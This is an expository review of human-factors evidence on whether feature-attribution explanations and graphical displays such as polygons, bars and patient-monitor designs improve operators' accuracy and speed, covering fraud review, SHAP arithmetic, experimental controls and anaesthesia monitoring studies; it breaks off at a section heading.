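# Do displays that explain a single AI prediction improve operator performance? The human-factors evidence

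## What is being compared and how performance is measured

Operators are people whose job is to monitor a process or decide on cases, such as those who watch over patients, industrial plants, payments or aircraft. They increasingly work with machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from past cases to make predictions about new ones. Many of these systems display the reasons for a prediction next to it. Designers hope this will help operators follow the good predictions and catch the bad ones.

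Fraud review at an online retailer is a typical setting. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) studied one such system in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. A model gives every card transaction a risk score between 0 and 1000. The retailer automatically approves transactions that score under 500, declines those above 617, and sends most of the rest to human analysts. An analyst opens one transaction and sees the score, the addresses, the goods, the device and the card's history. The display also shows six features of the transaction below this information, in red if they pushed the score towards fraud and green if they pushed it away. The analyst then approves the transaction, declines it or passes it to a senior colleague.

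The question is whether those six coloured rows make the analyst more accurate or faster than the score alone would. The wording needs care because display researchers and machine-learning researchers use similar terms for different comparisons.

### Three contrasts that are easy to confuse

The fraud analyst works with an individual-level display, which shows information about only one transaction. An aggregate dashboard summarises many cases. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) give the example of a city health department whose dashboard shows this year's flu cases alongside earlier years' cases, hospital admissions and school absences. This helps the department order vaccine, but it does not help a doctor decide about a patient.

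Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. A display about a single case can carry either kind. In the experiments of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model, and some of them saw its coefficients, which were 350,000 dollars per bathroom and 1,000 dollars per square foot. These coefficients are a global explanation because they apply to every apartment, but participants saw them on a screen about a single apartment.

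The term most likely to mislead is "object display", which comes from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. An object display draws several measured values as one shape, such as a polygon. *Information integration and the object display*, by Carswell and Wickens, contrasts this use of different dimensions of one perceptual object with a bar graph, which uses the same dimension of several separate objects. "Object" therefore refers to the drawn figure, not the number of patients or transactions on the screen. For example, *The Limits of Multiple Resource Theory in Display Formatting*, by Wickens, Boles and colleagues, compared polygons with bars in the 1980s, and each screen showed two simulated systems side by side. Such shapes interested researchers because of the emergent feature, a visible property such as symmetry that appears only when a viewer sees several values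 together.

The usual chart explaining a model's prediction has one bar per input. Although it describes a single case, it is still a bar graph in Carswell and Wickens's sense, so evidence in favour of object displays does not directly support it.

### How a feature attribution divides up a prediction

The coloured rows on the analyst's screen are a feature attribution, a local explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that several existing methods share one additive form:

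$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_M$$

Here f(x) is the prediction for the case x, φ₀ is the base value (the prediction one would expect knowing nothing about the case), and each of the other terms is the contribution of one of the M inputs. Some methods only approximate this sum. Lundberg and Lee's own method, SHAP, takes the contributions from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players:

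$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

F is the full set of inputs, S is any subset that leaves out input i, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The bracket at the end is the change in the expected prediction when input i is also known. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The result is the average change in the expected prediction when input i is revealed, taken over every order in which the inputs can be revealed one at a time.

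An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose a fraud model gives scores from 0 to 100 and uses two inputs, a shipping address that differs from the billing address and a newly opened account. The expected score is 20 when neither input is known, 30 when only the address is known, 40 when only the account is known, and 70 when both are known.

| Order in which the inputs become known | Contribution of the address | Contribution of the account |
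|---|---|---|
| Address, then account | 30 − 20 = 10 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| Account, then address | 70 − 40 = 30 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 20 | 30 |

The display would show a base value of 20, then +20 for the address and +30 for the account, which add up to the score of 70. The order matters because the two signs of fraud reinforce each other in this model, and averaging splits the extra points between them. Bar, waterfall and force plots show these same numbers in different ways.

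Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive attribution has three properties: the contributions sum to the prediction, a missing input gets zero, and an input's contribution doesn't fall when the model changes so that the input matters at least as much as before. The proof holds only once someone has defined what it means for an input to be missing. Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the main options in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. One can fill in a missing input with values drawn from a reference group of cases, or estimate it by conditioning on the inputs that are present. The two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent.

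The choice of reference group also affects the explanation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the base value comes from only the suspicious transactions that reach an analyst, instead of from all transactions. The expected score might then be 50 with nothing known, 55 with the address, 65 with the account and, as before, 70 with both. The address now gets +5 and the account +15. The address is a quarter of its former size on the analyst's chart, even though the transaction and the model are the same.

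Attribution methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An experiment on "explanations" therefore tests one method, with one reference, displayed in one way. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading attributions as causes. An attribution of +30 for a new account describes the model's arithmetic and does not mean that an older account would have made the purchase safer.

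### Four conditions

To separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction, an experiment must have people decide comparable cases under four conditions: alone, with the prediction only (the prediction-only condition), with the prediction and its explanation, and with the prediction and a placebo explanation. A placebo explanation is random or irrelevant, and is shown to test whether the content of explanations matters.

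| Comparison | What a difference measures |
|---|---|
| Person alone against prediction only | The effect of the prediction |
| Prediction only against prediction with explanation | What the explanation adds |
| Explanation against placebo explanation | The effect of the explanation's content |
| Placebo explanation against prediction only | The effect of having something there to read, whatever its content |

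Comparing people alone with people who have both a prediction and an explanation mixes the effect of the prediction with that of the explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues make this criticism of a well-known study in which five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. The anaesthetists did better with a SHAP-based system than on their own knowledge, but none of them worked with the prediction alone, so the gain may have come entirely from the prediction. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), participants predicted which university students would drop out. They were right in 65.5 per cent of cases before they saw the AI's suggestion and 72.3 per cent after. This gain also does not isolate the effect of explanations. It measures the benefit of the suggestion with or without an explanation, because the figures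 include a group who never saw one.

Placebo conditions are much rarer than the other three. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) and *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) report experiments with people working alone, with predictions, and with explained predictions, but no placebo. Amarasinghe and colleagues ran two placebo conditions, one listing randomly picked features and the other listing trivia such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

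Researchers disagree about what makes a fair placebo. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, used placebo explanations that merely restated the answer, such as "this age is best because it pays the most", and they consider random or false explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline. A random explanation may mislead people, so a real explanation can beat it without being useful. The prediction-only condition shows whether this has happened. If the real explanation beats the placebo but does no better than the prediction alone, its advantage came from the placebo making performance worse.

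Even with all four conditions, a comparison can mislead if the conditions differ in other ways. The model has to be equally accurate in each, which *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* checked for its two AI groups. Participants also need equal practice in each condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues had only three analysts, who all worked with the data first, then the score, then the explanations, and finally the placebos. The researchers suspect that by the placebo stage the analysts had become better at ignoring explanations.

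### Measures of performance

Accuracy is the share of cases that a person decides correctly. It can mislead when one outcome is rare. About 15 per cent of the transactions in the fraud study were fraudulent, so an analyst who approved everything would have been right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 82.2 per cent for the real analysts using the model's score. Studies therefore also report the true-positive rate, or recall (the share of frauds caught), and the false-positive rate (the share of honest customers turned away). Amarasinghe and colleagues also measured the revenue lost to wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. On that measure the score's benefit was small and not statistically significant, although accuracy had risen by almost six points. Most of the accuracy gain came from blocking fewer honest customers, and missed fraud costs the retailer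 more. An earlier study of the same task, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), measured accuracy on a sample in which half the transactions were fraudulent, a rate the analysts would never see at work.

Response time is measured from the appearance of a case to the decision or, in monitoring, from the start of a fault to its detection. A faster decision is an improvement only if accuracy does not fall. A few very slow decisions can pull the mean well above the median, as in Spillner and colleagues' study, where the mean time for the final decision was 13.2 seconds and the median was 5.9. Results also depend on what is counted as response time. Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes for each case that an analyst escalated, so a display that only reduced escalations would count as saving time.

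The area under the ROC curve suits tasks in which people give a graded judgement, such as a probability, rather than a yes or no. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold for raising an alarm changes. The area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case is rated higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. In an invented example, two of six patients deteriorate, which gives eight pairs of one patient who deteriorates and one who does not. A doctor who ranks six of those pairs correctly scores 0.75. Someone who always predicts the more common outcome can have high accuracy but scores only 0.5 on this measure. The area does not show at what rating the doctor would raise the alarm.

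Weight of advice measures how far a person moves towards the model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* it is

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

where u₁ is the person's first estimate, m the model's prediction and u₂ the final estimate. Someone who first estimates 40, sees a prediction of 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The ratio is undefined when the first estimate already matches the prediction, and it can become very large when the two are close. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports the measure after dropping gaps of less than five units and cutting the ratios off at 0 and 1. The absolute values hide direction, too: a person who retreated from 40 to 30 would also score 0.5. For yes-or-no decisions, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a simpler counterpart, the switch fraction,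 which counts how often people drop their first answer for the model's.

Both measures require people to give a first answer before they see the model's prediction, which changes the task. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had to answer first agreed with the AI less often than people who saw its recommendation immediately. Most operators see the score as soon as they open the case.

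Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) measures it in loan decisions as the share of cases in which people follow an incorrect recommendation. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. A display can reduce either error just by making people agree with the model more or less often, regardless of whether it is right. For that reason, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for telling good advice from bad and acting accordingly. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, 20 tested novices, so they provide limited evidence about operators.

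Workload is the mental effort a task demands. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental, physical and time demands, their own performance, effort and frustration. Lower workload is worth having if accuracy and speed stay the same, particularly on a long shift. But the ratings may depend on what people believe about a system. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes experiments on this possibility, in which people solved word puzzles believing that an AI was adapting the task to them, although the difficulty did not change. To attribute lower workload to an explanation, an experimenter should describe the system in the same terms to the group that sees the explanation and the group that sees only the prediction.

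### Why trust, satisfaction and acceptance are not performance

Many studies of explanations ask people whether they trust the system, like the explanation or feel sure of their decision. Raees and Papangelis distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Acceptance, the rate at which people go along with the model, does measure behaviour, but it counts accepting wrong advice the same as accepting right advice. An operator who accepts all the advice is only as accurate as the model alone.

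The fraud analysts show that people can feel more certain without performing significantly better. They said they were sure of 24 per cent of their decisions with the score alone and 36 per cent with explanations from LIME, another attribution method. The explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy or reduce the cost of their errors. The analysts also did not escalate significantly fewer cases, although one would expect them to if they were more certain.

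Shymanski and colleagues found a similar gap in an experiment with 189 people, who learned to choose the best age for claiming a US state pension. Those who practised with informative explanations later missed the best age by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 years for those who practised with empty ones, yet the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI. Nobody saw explanations during the test, so the result concerns learning, not help at the moment of decision. People who felt that the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors, but satisfaction with the AI had no significant relation to error.

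## Laboratory tests of shapes against separate bars

Since the 1980s, human-factors researchers have disagreed about whether people perform better with an object display or with separate bars. Their experiments used measured values, such as temperatures and flight readings, and involved no machine-learning models. Designers face the same question whenever they choose how to draw a model's reasons.

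### The proximity compatibility principle

Christopher Wickens and his colleagues at the University of Illinois argued that the best display depends on what the viewer has to do with the values. Under their proximity compatibility principle, values a person must combine mentally should be close together on the display, while values a person must read one at a time should be further apart. *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display* (Andre and Wickens, 1989) sets out the principle and distinguishes two kinds of task. In an integrated task, a person has to consider several readings together before responding, as when a pilot judges from flight readings whether the aircraft is likely to stall. In a focused task, the person needs one reading and has to ignore the rest.

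Two values count as "close" here if they are near each other, share a colour, or appear in the same form, such as digits. They are closer still when they belong to one drawn object. Andre and Wickens cite the cockpit's attitude indicator, which shows both pitch and bank with a single moving horizon because pilots often have to combine the two to make a level turn. The principle therefore predicts that operators will do better with a polygon than with separate bars in integrated tasks, and worse in focused ones.

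### Early results in favour of shapes

Wickens and colleagues first showed 24 people two values between 1 and 10, as two bars, two words, or one of each. One group made two unrelated judgements, whether one number was above 5 and whether the other was odd, and they were faster when the formats differed. A second group judged whether the numbers added up to more than 10, and mixed formats gave them no advantage. A third group judged whether either number was above 5, and they were faster when the formats matched.

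The same researchers then compared polygons with bars. Eight students each watched two simulated systems, each with an output that depended on two inputs. Occasionally one system failed when a coefficient in its equation gradually changed, so the output stopped following the inputs in the usual way. To say which system had failed, the student had to check three values against a memory of how they normally related. Students took 3.9 seconds with the polygon and 5.1 with the bars when the inputs added together, and 3.0 and 4.4 seconds when the inputs multiplied. The two displays took up the same visual angle and their values moved equally far and fast, so the polygon's advantage did not come from shorter eye movements or more noticeable motion.

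Carswell and Wickens (1984), in *Stimulus Integrality in Displays of System Input-Output Relationships*, found the same advantage with more people. Their 24 participants monitored two systems over three two-hour sessions and detected failures faster with a triangle than with bars at all three levels of difficulty.

Both failure-detection experiments used only an integrated task, so they could not show whether shapes make it harder to attend to a single value. *Proximity Compatibility and the Object Display* reports a test of both halves of the principle. People combined flight information better with a shape than with a separate bar graph, but they did worse with the shape when they had to attend to a single value. The principle predicts this trade-off. However, the designers had given the shape an emergent feature that helped people see when an aircraft was close to stalling. The advantage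 could have come from that feature, from drawing the values as one object, or from both.

Andre and Wickens returned to the stall task in three experiments with separate indicators, varying their colours and the distances between them. Participants either predicted how likely a stall was or recalled the value of one flight reading. Colour similarity had the effects that the principle predicts, but spatial closeness did not. In both tasks, performance depended mainly on how close the relevant indicators were to irrelevant ones. These results give little support for interpreting the principle as advice to put related readings side by side.

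### Mixed results from the same laboratory

Wickens's own group also found cases in which bars were better. Wickens (1991) summarised several for the US Army in *The Internal Model of Complex Dynamic Systems*. In one experiment, people monitored the temperatures of five centrally heated chambers for signs of abnormal heat flow. They saw separate bars, a pentagon or a schematic face whose features changed with the readings. The researchers had first adjusted the displays so that changes were equally noticeable in each. People did best with the bars. The bars' advantage over the pentagon was larger when people had to name the chamber, which requires more attention to individual values, than when they only had to notice that something was wrong.

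The group then had people average five changing values, a task chosen to need as much integration as possible, and this time the pentagon was clearly better. The researchers ran a third experiment to find out why the results differed. In the heating task each kind of failure corresponded to one variable, whereas in the earlier successes with shapes several variables together indicated a failure. The failures in the heating task also disturbed correlations between variables, not causal relations. They varied both factors, but people did better with bars throughout. Wickens called the issue unresolved.

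Two experiments on judgement rather than monitoring partly supported the principle. In a simulated flight mission, people weighed cues that differed in informativeness and reliability, which should be multiplied to give a cue's worth. A rectangle helped people combine the two quantities more than bars did, but it had no advantage when people had to attend to only one of them. In the other experiment, people used three cues to predict a value. A triangle and a set of bars worked equally well while all three cues mattered, but the bars were better once one cue became irrelevant.

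Wickens concluded from these studies that the more integration a task requires, the better an object display performs relative to separate bars, though the bars may still be better. This claim is weaker than the original prediction, and the heating experiments are consistent with it even though bars did better in them. A designer cannot use it to determine which display will be better for a particular task.

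### Bars can have emergent features too

Penelope Sanderson, John Flach and their colleagues suspected that the early comparisons had used poor bar graphs. In *Object vs Separate Displays for Process Failure Detection* (Buttigieg, Sanderson and Flach, 1988), they tested a triangle display, which had done better than weaker bar graphs in earlier research, against a bar graph with a strong emergent feature. People performed the integrated task better with the bars.

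In an invented example, the output of a healthy system is always the average of its two inputs, and a designer draws the output's bar midway between the input bars. When the system is healthy, the tops of the three bars form a straight line. Inputs of 40 and 80, for instance, should give an output of 60. If the output falls to 45 with the same inputs, the top of the middle bar drops below the line, and the viewer can see the failure without calculating an average.

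Suppose the designer draws the same three values as a triangle, with each value setting one corner's distance from a centre point. The two healthy cases produce triangles of different shapes, so the viewer has to learn a range of healthy triangles. Although the triangle is a single object, the three separate bars show the important relationship more clearly.

Sanderson, Flach and colleagues (1989), in *Object Displays Do Not Always Support Better Integrated Task Performance*, reported two studies in which people did better on an integrated task with a bar graph than with an object display. The bar graph had an emergent feature tied directly to what the person needed to know. The researchers also tried to replicate and generalise the earlier advantage for object displays, and could do neither. They concluded that shapes help only under limited conditions and that designers should look for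 useful emergent features instead. The 1988 and 1989 papers share three authors, so their findings are not independent.

The two camps disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. *Proximity Compatibility and the Object Display* had already argued that an object produces emergent features only when its dimensions are of the same kind. For example, the height and width of a rectangle are both lengths, and together they give it a shape and an area. A bar whose height shows one value and whose colour shows another has no comparable feature. Coury and Boulette (1992) report in *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays* that Carswell and Wickens later ran their own tests. Carswell and Wickens concluded that emergent features might explain the success of some displays better than the idea that viewers take in an object's dimensions as an inseparable whole. Coury and Boulette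 were not fully convinced. They pointed out that the tests used very easy judgements, which took only 300 to 400 milliseconds, and that such responses may have been too quick for the benefits of a true whole to appear.

Supporters of the emergent-features account then tested it, and their prediction failed. Sanderson, Haskell and Flach (1992), in *The Complex Role of Perceptual Organization in Visual Display Design Theory*, predicted that people would detect failures best with a display whose emergent features matched the task. In their first experiment, neither speed nor accuracy differed between that display and two others. In case people had not noticed what the feature meant, the researchers explained it in the second experiment and advised them how to use it. Speed now differed, but people were fastest with one of the other displays. The researchers suspected that some other aspect of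 how the eye groups lines had a stronger effect than the feature they had designed.

### The same readings as a polygon and as bars

Coury and Boulette's experiment used a system with four readings, Q, M, B and H, that could be in one of four states. The first five columns below give the ranges that define each state. The last two show what a viewer could look for in a polygon with Q at the top, M at the bottom, B on the left and H on the right, and in a row of bars in the order Q, M, B, H. That arrangement is chosen here for illustration.

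| State | Q | M | B | H | Polygon reaches towards | Step from Q to M, then from B to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25–51 | 49–75 | 0–26 | 74–100 | Lower right | Up, up |
| 2 | 25–51 | 49–75 | 74–100 | 0–26 | Lower left | Up, down |
| 3 | 49–75 | 25–51 | 0–26 | 74–100 | Upper right | Down, up |
| 4 | 49–75 | 25–51 | 74–100 | 0–26 | Upper left | Down, down |

Naming the state is an integrated task. With readings of Q = 30, M = 65, B = 10 and H = 85, the polygon stretches far to the right and some way down, which means State 1. In the bar display, M is higher than Q and H is higher than B, which also means State 1. Both displays therefore have an emergent feature that gives the answer. Under the proximity principle, the polygon should work better because it is a single object, while under the emergent-features account, the result depends on which pattern people find easier to see.

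Judging whether M is above 60 is a focused task. With bars, the viewer compares the top of one bar with the 60 mark on a scale that all the bars share. With the polygon, the viewer has to judge how far the bottom corner, where the edges from B and H meet, lies from the centre. Even if M stays at 65 and the system stays in State 1, changes in B and H alone can make the angle of that corner as narrow as 49 degrees or as wide as 79.

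Coury and Boulette trained 20 students to name the state, half with a polygon and half with four numbers. They then limited how long each reading stayed on the screen. Each student's limit was a fraction of that student's average response time at the end of training.

| Time allowed | Correct with numbers | Correct with polygon |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 98% | 93% |
| The student's own average | 90% | 81% |
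| Half of it | 88% | 80% |
| A quarter of it | 58% | 73% |

With no time limit, students took about 1.8 seconds with the polygon and 3.7 with the numbers, and the difference in accuracy was not significant. The polygon group was more accurate only under the tightest limit, even though its limits were shorter because its members had been faster to begin with. Its accuracy suffered most near the borderline, where Q and M are both close to 50. If Q is 49 and M is 51, for example, they fit all four states, and the student has to ignore them and look at B and H. In an earlier experiment by Coury's group on the same task, people were faster with the polygon than with numbers when the readings clearly belonged to one state, but slower at the borderline. People apparently find it hard to disregard part of a shape, as the proximity principle predicts.

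Coury and Boulette's 1992 experiment did not include bars. At Wright State University, Holt, Bennett and Flach (2011), in *Ambiguity and Content Mapping among Display Types*, gave people the same classification task with numbers, bars, the polygon and a new coordinate display. People were significantly more accurate and faster with the coordinate display. Bars and numbers were about equal, and the polygon was worst on both measures. Holt, Bennett and Flach (2015), in *Emergent Features and Perceptual Objects*, found a clear order for accuracy and latency combined, with the coordinate display best, followed by bars, numbers and then the polygon.

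The researchers designed the coordinate display using ecological interface design, which tries to make a system's rules directly visible. A simple version for the readings above would be a graph with Q minus M on one axis and B minus H on the other. Each state would have its own quarter of the graph, and a single dot would show the system's current state. The dot's position would depend on all four readings, but nobody could work out M from it.

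The Wright State results conflict with Coury and Boulette's on speed. Coury and Boulette's students were about twice as fast with the polygon as with numbers, whereas the people in the 2011 experiment were slower with it. Both teams used the same task, so the difference may come from how they drew the displays, trained people or chose the readings.

In *The effect of emergent features on judgments of quantity* (2008), Peebles, who worked independently of both camps, also found polygons worse than expected. He compared polygons, which he calls kiviat charts, with bar and line graphs. When people compared individual values, the shapes in the diagrams distorted their judgements in ways that matched familiar geometric illusions. When they combined several values into an overall comparison, they did worst with the polygon, although it is supposed to help with this kind of task. Their answers suggested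 that they read the figure as a whole when its shape allowed and otherwise read it value by value. Peebles used a wide range of values, so his polygons were often irregular.

### Which account fits the results better

For integrated tasks, the emergent-features account predicts the best display more accurately than the proximity principle does. It explains why a well-arranged bar graph can beat a triangle, and why the polygon came last at Wright State although it was the most obvious single object. The proximity principle predicts the wrong order in both cases. The principle is more accurate for focused tasks, where several experiments found that a shape makes it harder to attend to one value or ignore another. Designers have good reason to avoid a polygon if people will often need individual readings.

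The emergent-features account has a weakness, because nobody can reliably predict which feature people will notice. If researchers identify the feature only after seeing which display did best, the account cannot be proved wrong. Sanderson, Haskell and Flach made their prediction in advance, and it was wrong. The proximity principle is easier to apply before an experiment, because researchers can usually tell whether values belong to one object and whether a task combines them, but its predictions have often been wrong too.

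Researchers also disagree about whether a display that is good for integrated tasks must be bad for focused ones, as the proximity principle implies. Bennett and Flach (1992), in *Graphical Displays*, reviewed the laboratory research and concluded that it did not rule out a single display that serves both. They argued that a display can't be judged by its visual features alone, because people's tasks concern the system behind it. For instance, a polygon with numbers printed at its corners might let a viewer read the overall state from the shape and individual values from the numbers.

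Practice may matter as well. The students in these experiments had at most a few hours with a display. An anaesthetist may use the same patient monitor for years and could learn to see patterns that a newcomer would miss.

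## Patient monitors that show one patient's state at a glance

Researchers can use hospital monitors to test graphical displays on people who read displays as part of their job. A conventional monitor shows each measurement, such as heart rate or blood pressure, as a separate number and often as a moving trace, and the clinician has to combine them. Drews and Westenskow (2006), in *The right picture is worth a thousand numbers*, judged that this arrangement does not support anaesthetists as well as it could. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tested alternatives that draw a patient's measurements as shapes, bars or pictures of organs. These displays show measurements rather than a model's reasons for a prediction, so the tests are evidence about how to draw information, not about whether explanations help.

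Clinicians miss some abnormal values on conventional monitors. In *A measure of intraoperative attention to monitor displays*, researchers put 439 false abnormal values on the monitor during 60 real operations and timed how long eight anaesthesia residents (doctors training in the specialty) took to notice them. The residents took 61 seconds on average, and they never noticed 16 per cent of the values, which stayed on the screen for five minutes. They were slowest while putting the patient to sleep, when they were busiest. Some of this delay presumably comes from residents looking away from the monitor, and a better picture on the same screen may not shorten that part.

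### Numbers, bars and a hexagon

In *Visual display format affects the ability of anesthesiologists to detect acute physiologic changes*, Gurushanthaiah, Weinger and Englund (1995) tested three formats already available on a commercial anaesthesia machine. The first showed only numbers. The second, called a "histogram", had a marker that slid up and down a scale for each measurement, with the normal range shaded. The third, called a "polygon", was a hexagon that was regular when the patient was well and became distorted as measurements moved away from their ideal values. Thirteen residents and five volunteers without medical training watched a simulated display, and their only task was to detect changes in the values.

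The residents were significantly faster and more accurate with either graphical format than with numbers. More exposure to the displays did not improve their performance. The format made no significant difference to the volunteers, but there were only five of them, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. The researchers concluded that clinical displays need testing on the people who will use them.

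Both shapes and bars outperformed the numbers, so this result does not favour shapes over bars. The numeric format was also a weak comparison. Andrade, Quinlan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine*, a review of 16 experiments on clinicians, that it had neither the traces nor the colour coding of an ordinary monitor. The histogram printed each value below its scale, so residents who used it had the numbers as well as the bars.

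The manufacturer dropped the polygon from its next machine because very few customers used it. Drews and Westenskow, whom Andrade and colleagues cite, suggested that clinicians were reluctant to give up a familiar display, and they also found a fault in how the polygon was drawn. To make a healthy patient's hexagon regular, the designers had to draw every measurement's normal value as a spoke of the same length. If each spoke starts at zero, a fall in blood oxygen saturation from 98 to 88 per cent, which is an emergency, shortens its spoke by about a tenth. A fall in heart rate from 70 to 63 beats a minute, which is usually harmless, shortens its spoke by about the same amount, so the two changes look equally serious.

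### A display for diagnosing shock

The residents in Gurushanthaiah and colleagues' study only had to notice changes. Blike and colleagues (1999), in *A graphical object display improves anesthesiologists' performance on a simulated diagnostic task*, gave 11 anaesthetists a harder task. Each screen showed one patient's heart rate, pressures and cardiac output (the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute). The anaesthetists had to decide whether the patient was in shock, a dangerous failure of the circulation, and if so, which of five causes was responsible. The researchers had based the graphical display on interviews with cardiac anaesthetists about how they make this diagnosis.

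The anaesthetists recognised the absence of shock 1.0 second faster with the graphical display than with the numbers, and identified the cause of shock 1.4 seconds faster. Accuracy rose by 1.4 per cent for recognising shock and 4.1 per cent for identifying its cause. All four differences were statistically significant, but everyone used the numbers first and the graphical display second, on the same ten sets of readings, so practice could explain some or all of the gain.

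The two displays also differed in more than format. The graphical one had a dial for vascular resistance, which is how strongly the blood vessels oppose the flow of blood, while the numeric one left the viewer to work it out:

$$\text{resistance} = \frac{\text{mean arterial pressure} - \text{central venous pressure}}{\text{cardiac output}}$$

Two invented patients both have an arterial pressure of 60 and a venous pressure of 2. The first is bleeding and has a cardiac output of 2.9 litres a minute, which gives a resistance of (60 − 2) ÷ 2.9 = 20. The second has a severe allergic reaction that has widened the blood vessels, and an output of 5.8 litres a minute, which gives a resistance of 10. If the normal value is about 17, the dial points above normal for the first patient and below it for the second. An anaesthetist who sees only the numbers has to do the division or recognise the pattern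 from experience. Some of the display's advantage may have come from showing resistance, which the designers could have printed as a sixth number.

The same group's next experiment, from 2000, tested which elements of the display mattered. *Evaluations of physiological monitoring displays* (Görges and Staggers, 2008), a review of 31 studies, summarises it. Seven anaesthetists used the numbers, the full display, and a version of the display without its shapes. With the full display, they identified causes faster but recognised the patient's state less accurately. They made the fewest errors about causes with the version without shapes. Describing Blike's display as faster but no more accurate therefore fits this experiment but not the first. The low number of errors without shapes also counts against the idea that the shapes themselves improved diagnosis, but the anaesthetists had more practice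 with that version because they used it in both sessions and the other two in only one.

Zhang and colleagues then compared Blike's graphical display with a complete commercial monitor. According to Andrade and colleagues, 12 anaesthetists handled four simulated emergencies, which the researchers paused to ask about the patient. The anaesthetists knew the current readings better with the commercial monitor in three emergencies, and understood the patient's condition better with the graphical display in one. The proximity compatibility principle predicts roughly this trade-off between combining values and reading them singly, though the advantage for understanding appeared only once.

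### Simulated operations

Later experiments used mannequins in mock operating theatres, where the anaesthetist had to treat the patient as well as name the problem. In *Evaluation of a graphical cardiovascular display in a high fidelity simulator*, Drews, Agutter and colleagues (2003) tested a display that was designed with emergent features and drew the circulation as a pipe. Blood entered on the left and passed through the lungs, where the pipe turned from blue to red, and the height of each section showed the value measured there. Twenty anaesthetists had a commercial monitor and a second screen, which showed the pipe to half of them and the same values as numbers to the other half. This control is fairer than most because both groups had the same information.

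The anaesthetists who used the pipe display detected and treated poor blood supply to the heart sooner than those without it. They were no faster at detecting an allergic reaction to mismatched blood, because they did not notice the display's signs of changing vascular resistance. The designers later made those signs more prominent. Workload ratings did not differ between the groups.

The same laboratory tested the revised display on 16 anaesthetists, and this time the experts who ranked their performance did not know which display each had used. Görges and Staggers report that performance was better with the graphical display for mild pain, reduced blood flow to the heart muscle and heart failure, but no different for blood loss or acute lung failure. Workload was again unchanged. Wachter and colleagues also found mixed results with a lung-shaped display, which helped 19 anaesthetists detect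 and treat two of five breathing problems faster. For two others, those using the new display made more wrong diagnoses, but the difference was not statistically significant.

New displays can also worsen clinicians' performance. Jungk and colleagues added a display of 35 measurements to a simulated monitor. Three of the anaesthetists who had it failed to identify blood loss, which everyone without it recognised. Eye tracking showed that the anaesthetists relied heavily on the new display and that eight never used the ordinary monitor beside it. The researchers then removed little-used measurements and rearranged the rest. Eight other anaesthetists all identified the blood loss with the revised display, faster than the first experiment's control group, but the researchers did not test a new control group.

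The choice of comparison affects many of these results. Andrade and colleagues describe an early experiment by Michels and colleagues in which the control group had to switch between four screens for information that the graphical display showed on one. Drews and Doig found that intensive care nurses were 30 per cent faster with a display that combined a graphic, eight-hour trends and numbers, but their control group saw only the numbers, so the trends alone could explain the gain. Effken and colleagues' first ecological display helped nurses start treatment sooner than strip charts did. The group later compared a different ecological display with bar charts in a study of 32 intensive care nurses and found no significant difference in the time to start treatment or in workload. The two studies also used different tasks, but the second result fits the laboratory finding that graphical displays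 have less of an advantage over bars than over numbers.

In one of the successful designs, Tappan and colleagues made a small change to the monitor by adding a triangle beside each measurement. The triangle grew with the probability, estimated by an algorithm, that the value had changed. With the triangles, the 22 anaesthetists noticed changes an average of 14.4 seconds sooner and missed 11.2 per cent of them, compared with 18.8 per cent without. Of these displays, this one is the closest to a machine-learning prediction. The triangle indicated that a value had probably changed but gave no reason for that estimate, so the experiment measured the benefit of an alert rather than an explanation.

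### Showing less of the record

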